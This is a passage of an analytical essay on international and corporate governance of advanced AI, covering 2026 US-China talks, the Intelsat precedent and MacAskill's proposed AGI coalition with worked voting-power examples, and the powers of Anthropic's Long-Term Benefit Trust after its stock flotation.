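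These safeguards would help, but each has a weakness. If any of the nine could use the switch alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or as a threat, the yearly chance of at least one shutdown would be about 17%. Dividing the weights would protect a stored model, but a running model needs its weights in usable form, so the host might copy them from the machines unless special hardware prevented it. The allies would have more lasting influence through the supply of chips, because the host would still need new ones. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the equipment for making them, and Taiwan could refuse to manufacture them.

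### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these plans would require. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of President Trump's term "super intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

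Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this. At a summit of Pacific economies the same day, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Fox News reported that he had said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his administration had also just restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

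A monopoly that included both countries therefore looks out of reach for now. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expect the talks to produce a way to report incidents, but not joint technology or comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI for its leaders to believe they can catch up, so they have little reason to accept a system that would keep them behind.

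An allied project is easier to imagine. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on 15 November on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. But the declaration doesn't create a shared laboratory, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed it. China is developing its own chips and has ordered few of the Nvidia chips that the United States allows it to buy. If China succeeds, Belfield's chip agreement would have less influence over it.

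Belfield's plan also relied partly on an executive order that required American developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the White House Accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary promises instead. Even the incident channel may need binding rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other.

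## Shared international ownership on the Intelsat model

CERN's members pay for research and get scientific papers in return. Governments can also set up a joint project as investors, so that those who put in more money get more of the profits and more votes. The main precedent is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which began carrying telephone calls and television between continents in 1965. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a draft treaty that would apply a similar structure to AGI.

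### The founding of Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. He accepted their advice to land on the moon and to build a global satellite communications system, a technology the Americans already led in.

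AT&T, which ran almost all of America's international telephone service, wanted to build its own satellite system. It planned to use medium orbits, where satellites move across the sky, so the system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations. Most calls ran between America and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist. It also preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

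In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to set up the satellite system with other countries. American negotiators avoided the United Nations because they expected poor countries to demand one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would stall. European governments considered a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

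The governments reached an agreement in August 1964, only two years after the American law. They saved time by making it temporary. The United States got the control it wanted for the first few years and in return promised to negotiate a permanent treaty, by which time everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk.

### Shares, charges and votes

Each member had a quota that fixed its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic, but they also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 members. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Of the expected $200 million cost, the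 United States would pay $122 million and Britain $16.8 million.

Members also paid for the capacity they used. Part of each charge covered running costs, and the rest repaid the members' investment with a return, in proportion to their quotas. If this second part came to $20 million in a year, Britain, with a quota of 8.4%, would have received $1.68 million. If it also accounted for 8.4% of the traffic, it would have paid in the same amount. If it accounted for 12%, it would have paid in $2.4 million, and the extra $720,000 would have gone to members whose quotas were larger than their shares of the traffic.

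Ordinary matters required only a majority of votes, so the United States, with 61%, could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% in total. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5%, so they needed another four points from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each supply alone.

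If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

New members could together hold at most 17% of the quotas, and existing members' quotas would shrink proportionally. The American share, initially 61%, could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

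The permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, loosened American control. Votes now depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40%. Any excess was shared equally among the other governors. COMSAT also had to hand over the management of the system by 1979. Under the treaty's voting article, reproduced by JAXA as *Article IX*, the board could make a substantive decision if at least four governors with two thirds of the votes agreed, or if all but three governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could keep the others from reaching two thirds, but it needed three other governors on its side to stop them from using the second rule.

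As other countries made more calls, their shares of Intelsat grew, and COMSAT lost its majority without anyone expelling it or seizing its property. By 1996 COMSAT held 19%, still the largest stake, according to the congressional auditor GAO.

### Who gained

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that Intelsat achieved most of what its founders wanted and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

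The United States probably gained the most, since it got a propaganda victory, the type of satellite it preferred, and an American company running the system. Its allies got a say in decisions and free use of inventions that Intelsat paid for. Poor countries got a service that AT&T might not have offered them, and by 1983 Intelsat had 109 members. It is less clear how much poor countries owed to shared ownership, because AT&T never built its satellite network and a regulator might have made it serve them anyway.

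The Americans also had power that didn't depend on votes. When France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie in the 1970s, they needed American rockets to launch them. The United States agreed on the condition that the two countries not use the satellites commercially, which protected Intelsat from a competitor. The experience helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

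### From treaty organisation to private company

The founders wanted both universal service and a commercial system, and wrote both aims into the 1964 treaty. The permanent treaty, reproduced by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, made providing satellite capacity "on a commercial basis" Intelsat's "prime objective". Because commerce was part of the mission from the start, its later importance is weak evidence that Intelsat drifted from that mission.

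The two aims became harder to combine once Intelsat had rivals. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and transoceanic fibre-optic cables by the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged far more. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, this is one reason rich members stopped supporting the organisation. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to use satellites to win over poor countries.

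Congress then used the American market to force Intelsat to privatize. According to a US Senate report, the bill that became its law of 2000 would deny Intelsat direct access to American customers until it became private. Intelsat privatized in July 2001. The United States held about a fifth of the shares by then, but it could still pressure the other members because they wanted American customers. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005, it filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and its Luxembourg-based competitor SES took it over in 2025. The merger plan, reproduced by ITSO (2026), promised savings and growth in profitable markets.

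ITSO is the small intergovernmental body that remained after the sale to oversee the old public-service duties. In 2007 its members approved a treaty amendment to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies that they regard as their "Common Heritage". ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) still discusses how to apply the amendment.

Intelsat's members chose privatization openly rather than drifting into it. The organisation lost its purpose mainly because rich members could get the same service elsewhere. Neglect explains little of this, since the satellites worked and the organisation had customers.

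### The proposal for AGI

Forethought tentatively prefers the coalition proposed in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" to a national project. The coalition's stated aim is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares, though companies would get no votes.

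| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the members raised that much and nobody paid for the reserved tenth, the United States would pay about $580 billion for its 52%.

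Like Intelsat, the organisation would hire companies to do the technical work. It might contract development to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The organisation would own the resulting models. Kill switches and divided model weights would give the other founders some physical control.

Members would need permission to use more than 10^27 operations to train any model outside the project, and would have to show that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one proposed for the Multinational AGI Consortium, so Switzerland could still have trained Apertus. The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

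Countries that stayed out but accepted the limit and didn't attack members would count as "in good standing". They would get access to some of the models, part of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke these conditions would lose all trade related to AI. But only members could buy advanced chips, which under the draft include Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. A country in good standing would therefore depend on the project for AI that it might otherwise have built itself.

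The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first.

### Which coalitions win

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, because its 52% is a simple majority. For major decisions, MacAskill's proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions include which company develops the models, what limits the models' guidelines must contain, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

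For the calculations below, suppose that countries have bought all the shares for sale, that the reserved shares carry votes, and that each of the eight allies holds 1.875%.

| Supporters | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five allies | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails: too few votes |
| United States, five allies and newcomers with 6% | 67.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
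| United States and all eight allies | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States, four allies and every other country | 92.5% | 5 | Passes | Fails: too few founders |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block any major decision. Any four of its founding allies can also do so together, although they have only 7.5% of the votes between them. The countries outside the founding group have 33%, which is just too little to block a decision that all nine founders support. If those countries all vote no, they need only one founding ally to join them to defeat a proposal.

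The draft treaty weakens this protection because it requires only two thirds of the votes and omits the condition about founders. Shares owned by companies also carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold 77% of the equity, and the United States, with 52%, would have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

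The same would be true on the day the project began, before anyone had bought the shares for sale. If the reserved shares didn't carry votes either, which the draft leaves unclear, the American share of the vote would be 52/67, or about 78%. Whether the limits on American power are "meaningful", as MacAskill calls them, depends in this draft on who buys the remaining shares. Adding the founders' condition to the treaty would fix this, as would setting the American vote at 52% however many shares companies owned.

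### The Banzhaf index

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure that power. He listed every coalition that could win a vote and counted how often each member was critical, meaning the coalition would lose if that member left. If member *i* is critical in *c*ᵢ winning coalitions, its Banzhaf index is *c*ᵢ divided by the sum of all members' counts. In one of his examples, a New York county board, a member with 21 of the 115 votes was never critical and so had no power.

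Suppose four invented states share an AI project. Arden has 52% of the votes, Borra 20%, Cass 16% and Dunmore 12%. Under a two-thirds rule, six coalitions win:

- Arden and Borra (72%)
- Arden and Cass (68%)
- Arden, Borra and Cass (88%)
- Arden, Borra and Dunmore (84%)
- Arden, Cass and Dunmore (80%)
- all four states (100%).

Arden is critical in all six. Borra is critical in the first and fourth, and Cass in the second and fifth. Dunmore is never critical, because Arden and Dunmore together have only 64% and every winning coalition that includes Dunmore would also win without it. The counts are 6, 2, 2 and 0, so Arden's index is 6/10, or 60%.

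An added rule could also require two thirds of the members, here three of the four, to agree. Each coalition of three that includes Arden would still win, but it would lose if any member left, so all three would be critical. If all four agreed, only Arden would be critical. The counts would become 4 for Arden and 2 for each of the others.

| State | Votes | Index: simple majority | Index: two thirds of votes | Index: two thirds of votes and of members |
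|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 52% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Borra | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Cass | 16% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Dunmore | 12% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Dunmore pays 12% of the costs in every case, but its influence depends entirely on the voting rule. A small country considering joining the AGI project should therefore care more about the founders' condition than about another percentage point of equity.

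The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic for allies who usually vote together. It also ignores pressure exerted outside the vote, such as a Dutch refusal to supply chipmaking equipment.

### A project that becomes a government

MacAskill wants several countries to share control partly because he thinks the project might end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he wrote with Hadshar, argues for this in three steps:

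1. If developers can make AGI reliably follow its guidelines, the first project to build it will choose those guidelines, and its governing board will probably have the last word on what they mean.
2. AGI might then improve itself so fast that the project soon has superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The project could automate most of the economy, build an army quickly and stop anyone else from catching up.
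3. If nobody checked the project in time, its board would decide what happened to the rest of the world. It might give power back, but only if it chose to.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which requires progress to be very fast, continue for a long time and need little from anyone outside the project. The need for chip factories, power stations and laboratory experiments could slow progress, and competitors might catch up in the meantime. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that none of this is certain and argue only that the possibility is serious enough to influence how governments design a project. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility of slower progress.

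MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) use a simple model in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* to explain why several governments are safer than one. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is then 20% if one leader controls the project, but 0.2^4, or 0.16%, if four leaders would have to conspire.

The model assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, but a war or an economic crisis could bring authoritarians to power in several countries at once. Suppose such a crisis occurs a tenth of the time, and each leader's chance of being authoritarian is 60% during a crisis and about 15.6% otherwise, so that the average stays at 20%. The chance that all four are authoritarian is then about 1.3%, which is eight times the original figure but still much lower than 20%. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of the essay, makes a similar objection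 and would rather design global governance to survive several failures at once than concentrate power in one place.

The model also assumes that several leaders have to agree. Under the draft treaty, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions would still be 20%.

Sharing control would make the project less likely to become a dictatorship but harder for outsiders to resist. Hadshar and MacAskill think a private company is less likely than a state to become a world government, because its own government can step in. Other countries might restrain a single state by threatening war or withholding chips, but they would find it harder to restrain a coalition, which would have larger armies and might control the whole chip supply. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population, and for everyone else a more powerful project run by nine governments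 might not be an improvement.

The essay replies that going from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people increases the diversity of moral views far more than expanding that coalition to represent eight billion. This may be true, but people outside the coalition still could not vote out those who governed them. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, prefers widely held private companies to this kind of state control.

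### Restraint or cover for the leading state

The higher voting threshold would let the allies stop the United States from making some changes, but it wouldn't let them impose anything. If they wanted a rule that no government may use the models to watch its political opponents, they would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block action against its own violations. Baruch's atomic plan of 1946 would have removed this kind of veto.

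Much would also depend on what counts as a major decision. The draft's list includes when to deploy a model but doesn't define deployment. If the project built a model that could do AI research, the United States might argue that using it inside the laboratory to design the next model wasn't a major decision. The United States could then approve that use alone, and the allies might get their first vote six months later, on a far more powerful system. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an American project avoids this problem by requiring approval before internal use.

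Where members buy votes, rich countries also tend to dominate because they can more easily afford them. Druschke and Nievas (2026) studied more than 60 international organisations and found that a vote in the International Monetary Fund costs low-income countries 26 times as much, relative to the size of their economies, as it costs rich ones. High-income countries hold 70% of the votes. According to the World Inequality Database's summary (2026), the study also found that organisations with concentrated votes direct a disproportionate amount of money to countries aligned with their most powerful members. This doesn't prove that the votes caused the favouritism, but it is the kind of capture to expect in an AI project with a 52% shareholder.

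The kill switches and the allies' control of the chip supply might restrain the United States more than votes would. Lukas Finnveden has suggested a milder kill switch, with each founder owning a fraction of the chips and able to destroy only those. One mistaken or hostile government could then damage the project but not end it. The allies would have to keep control of enough chips for the threat to matter, though half of all the computing power would be in the United States.

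Without such threats, the design would mostly let the United States share the cost and blame for its decisions with eight other governments. Washington would still choose the budget, the size of training runs and the daily use of the system. But unlike in a purely American project, the allies would have access to information and a formal right to object, so a president who wanted to misuse the system would have to deceive or defy them.

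### Commerce and competitors

The profit rules could conflict with the AGI project's aim of benefiting all humanity. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, the United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American. Countries in good standing would share $100 billion, half split equally among them and half divided by population. India would get about $6 per person.

These shares would give the members with the most votes a reason to favour profitable customers. For instance, the project might sell most of its computing time to banks and drug companies in rich countries, and offer slower models to schools in poor ones. Each decision could make commercial sense, and the members might never vote to abandon universal access. Intelsat had a rule against price discrimination to prevent something similar. The draft treaty promises other countries access to certain models but doesn't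 require equal prices or quality.

Competitors could also change what members wanted from the project. If a Chinese laboratory built an equally good system, or cheaper training methods let small companies do so, the project would no longer have a monopoly to protect or large profits to share. Its American members might then want to sell it. The draft allows members to transfer the project's intellectual property to a private company by a two-thirds vote. In the cases where the United States alone holds two thirds of the votes, it could return AGI to a private owner over the objections of every other member.

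### What satellites can't tell us

Intelsat is good evidence that governments can quickly build a valuable commercial technology together, even when one of them starts with most of the votes. It also shows that a leading state may accept less control than it could have taken. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted other countries' goodwill and needed them to allow ground stations on their territory.

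The same incentives may not exist for AGI. MacAskill lists reasons for the United States to join, such as sharing the cost, recruiting foreign researchers and securing its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to close their markets or build a rival. He thinks these arguments would be much stronger if American leaders believed that superintelligence was near, but that they probably won't believe this.

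Governments also controlled more of the technology in 1964. Nobody could launch a satellite without a state's rocket, whereas today private companies own nearly all the chips and employ most of the researchers that an AI project needs. The United States also depends more on its allies now, which would strengthen the allies' position in negotiations but might slow the talks.

Military use is a more serious difference. Armed forces could build their own satellites and leave Intelsat to carry ordinary calls. But a general-purpose AI system that designs medicines may also be able to plan cyberattacks, so members couldn't easily separate the commercial project from the military one. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest giving full technical access only to a small group of founding members.

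The temporary treaty may be the hardest feature to copy. Europe accepted American control in 1964 because it expected to be in a stronger position when negotiations reopened, and it was. With AGI, the allies' position could weaken instead. If the project succeeded and the United States gained control of the models, negotiations on the permanent treaty would begin just when the United States least needed the allies' money, researchers and chips. The allies would have to secure any limit on the American vote before the first large training run, while they could still withhold resources the project needed.

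## The trust that elects Anthropic's board

Unlike Intelsat's members, who got their votes by paying for satellites, the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors have put in no money and receive none of the profits. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to put a frontier AI company partly under the control of people who don't gain financially from its decisions. Anthropic still has private owners, who expect a return, so the trust can't show how an AI system would fare without owners.

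### How a purpose trust works

In an ordinary trust, someone hands property to trustees, who must manage it for named beneficiaries. If parents leave a house in trust for their daughter, she has a reason to watch the trustee, and she can take him to court if he lets his brother live there rent-free.

English judges long refused to uphold most trusts that nobody could enforce in court. In 1804 a court considered a will that left money to the Bishop of Durham for whatever acts of "benevolence and liberality" he chose. It held the trust invalid because nobody could have asked a judge to make the bishop carry it out. Charitable trusts were the main exception, since the Attorney General can enforce them on the public's behalf, but the purposes in this will were too broad to count as charitable.

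A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. The founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family set one up in 2022. They gave the trust all the voting shares and gave the other shares, about 98% of the total, to a nonprofit, so private owners no longer collect Patagonia's profits. Anthropic's founders and investors, by contrast, kept their shares.

Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, allows purpose trusts and lets a trust's founding document say who may enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but the people whom Anthropic's products might harm are not given that right.

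When a company and its shareholders gain from a risky release, this makes trustees more likely to face a lawsuit for being too strict than for being too lenient. Suppose Wexcombe AI had a similar trust, and the trustees let the company release its flaw-finding model, which attackers then used to shut down 30 hospitals. The hospitals couldn't enforce the trust, because they are not beneficiaries. Wexcombe and its shareholders could, but the company wanted the release, and it doubled the value of the shares. If the trustees had instead found a way to block the release, both would have had a reason to sue.

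Delaware company law also lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, if together they own at least $2 million of stock. That is about a millionth of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, so a small foundation that worried about AI could buy enough stock to sue. But it would be suing the directors rather than the trustees, and it would probably lose, because the law protects directors who were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could have made.

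### The design of 2023

Anthropic created a special stock for the trust, called Class T, when it closed a large funding round in 2023. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees would at first be able to elect one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* called it remarkable that the founders were giving up control of their board.

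The trust is designed to have five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, mainly to keep the arrangement under Delaware law. Anthropic chose the original trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year so that trustees regularly have to satisfy their colleagues.

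Short terms make a dissenting trustee easy to remove. If three trustees usually agree with management and two usually don't, the three may be able to replace the other two within a year, assuming a simple majority is enough. Neither shareholders nor the public could vote to keep them. The same rule would let three strict trustees remove two lenient ones, but the company, unlike its critics, has a right to be consulted about replacements.

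The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. It must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

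Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree
- the trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trustees can elect most of the board
- a supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, even if every trustee objects.

The lawyers describe the supermajority vote as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required majority rises over time because the company will have more experience with the trust and more powerful technology. The lawyers also say that Anthropic regards the trust as a "modest experiment", which seems fair because investors can abolish it.

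### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rearranged its shares for its stock market flotation in November 2026. Anthropic lists five classes in its prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board; generally no other votes | None |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of the other directors | None |
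| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors and the founders personally | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders wanted extra votes because they own fairly little of the company. They divided their shares almost equally, leaving each with a modest stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders hold about $23 billion each in a company worth $2 trillion, or roughly 8% in total. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four can therefore direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, although together they own less than 5% of the company. Protos also notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

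The founders also have votes from their own Class A shares, which bring their total from 50.1% to at least 54%.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares alongside the public. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, about $1 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% of the company.

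### The seventh director

The trust's majority on the board depends on a director it can't choose alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

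Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal right to elect most of the board has therefore helped a founder gain a say in who fills the remaining seats in that majority.

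If the trust's three directors always voted together, and the founders' three did the same, the board would in effect have three voters: the trust's group, the founders' group and the seventh director. Any two could outvote the third. On the Banzhaf index, each would have a third of the power, so the seventh director would have as much as either group. This is a reasonable way to share control, because neither the trust nor the founders can run the company without persuading someone else.

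An empty seventh seat on the board could favour the founders. Before the flotation, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. If that rule still applies, the founders' three directors would win every ordinary vote that split three against three. They could then gain more by rejecting the trust's nominees than by accepting one.

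### Dismissing the chief executive

Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to do so. The trustees could choose directors who wanted a new chief executive, but they couldn't dictate how those directors voted, because directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement.

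Amodei is also a director and would normally leave the room for a vote on his own job. Under Delaware's default rule, a decision needs a majority of the directors present. Four of the other six would have to vote against him, so the trust's three directors would need the support of the seventh director or one of the founders' choices. If the seventh seat were empty, only five directors would be voting, and the trust's three could dismiss him without other support. An empty seat would hurt the founders in this case, though it might help them in most others.

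A board vote to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might not be final. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from investors and from staff who owned equity brought him back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. One difference is that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's must give investors' interests some weight. But Anthropic's employees also own shares, and many might follow Amodei to another company. The directors would have to consider that risk even if they had the votes to dismiss him.

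### Halting a release

Anthropic's managers decide when to release a model, and the board can overrule them. The trust can intervene only through the directors it elects. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, which is true only if enough directors agree with the trust.

Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, two directors chosen by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they are well placed to hear about a dangerous model early. The trustees may hear later, because the examples of decisions that Anthropic must report to them in advance do not include ordinary product launches. If the trustees learned of a planned release only three days beforehand, they could call the three directors they chose, but would still need a fourth director's vote before the release.

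The directors would also have to consider the cost of a delay. Rijo reports that Broadcom's financing for Anthropic's chips, worth up to $42 billion, charges 9% interest, which is added to the debt. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, six months' interest would come to about $1.9 billion, whether or not the new model was earning anything. Google can also tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Both suppliers can therefore make a delay more expensive without needing a seat on the board. But Anthropic has raised enough cash to survive a delay of several months, so its directors couldn't easily claim that they had no choice.

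The company warns investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. This warning would help directors defend a decision to halt a release, but it doesn't oblige them to halt one.

### Selling the company

A Delaware company usually needs approval from its board, and then from holders of a majority of the votes, to merge. The founders' 50.1% is enough to approve or reject a sale in the shareholder vote, so any four of the seven founders can block one. On the board, the founders' three directors could approve a sale with the seventh director's support, even if the trust's three directors all objected. The trust can't prevent a sale alone unless one of its agreements with the company gives it a separate veto.

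A bidder couldn't outvote the founders by buying shares on the stock market, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that the structure could obstruct a merger or an unwanted offer for the company's shares. This helps protect the mission from a hostile bidder, but it wouldn't protect the mission if the four founders decided to sell.

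The trustees can't sell the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it anyway, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to The Standard. But the new holder could replace most of the directors, and the charter gives directors a lot of freedom to balance profit against public benefit.

### Changing or ending the trust

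Public investors can't end the trust alone, and apparently neither can the founders alone or the employees alone. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule it together, that would explain why employees have a class of shares with no claim on profits and a vote only on "certain limited matters".

It would also greatly change who can override the trustees. In 2023 that power belonged to a supermajority of all stockholders, most of them outside investors. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's partly because a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement. If the founders and employees now hold that power, it protects investors only when those insiders agree with them.

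If ending the trust required 75% of the general vote and the Class F share counted towards the total, the founders would start with about 54% and need another 21 points from other shareholders. Without the Class F share, they would start with about 8% and need another 67 points. Creating the share would then have made the trust much easier to abolish, even with the 75% threshold unchanged. If the employees must consent separately, however, the founders can't end the trust without them.

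Employees would be an imperfect check. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they are often the first to know when managers take a risk. But their savings depend on the share price and their careers on the founders. If the trust halted a profitable model, employees would lose money and could help to abolish the trust.

Before the company filed its prospectus, loops studied its charter and found nothing in it that let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust's founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The company had also kept secret a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint. This was a poor arrangement for a body meant to reassure the public, because outsiders could not tell how secure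 its powers were.

### The trust's record

The trust was slow to use its power to appoint directors. It chose its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, about a year after Anthropic created the trust. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. By October 2026, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, had also joined the board.

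Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. The trust was entitled to four of the seven directors but had only three of the six in office. For at least four months, Amodei would have decided any vote on which the board split evenly. In the same period, Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus and designed the share that gives its founders 50.1% of the vote. The trust might have supported that plan anyway, and good candidates for such a board may be hard to find. Still, the vacancy weakened the trust while Anthropic was making perhaps its most important decisions since 2023 about who controls it.

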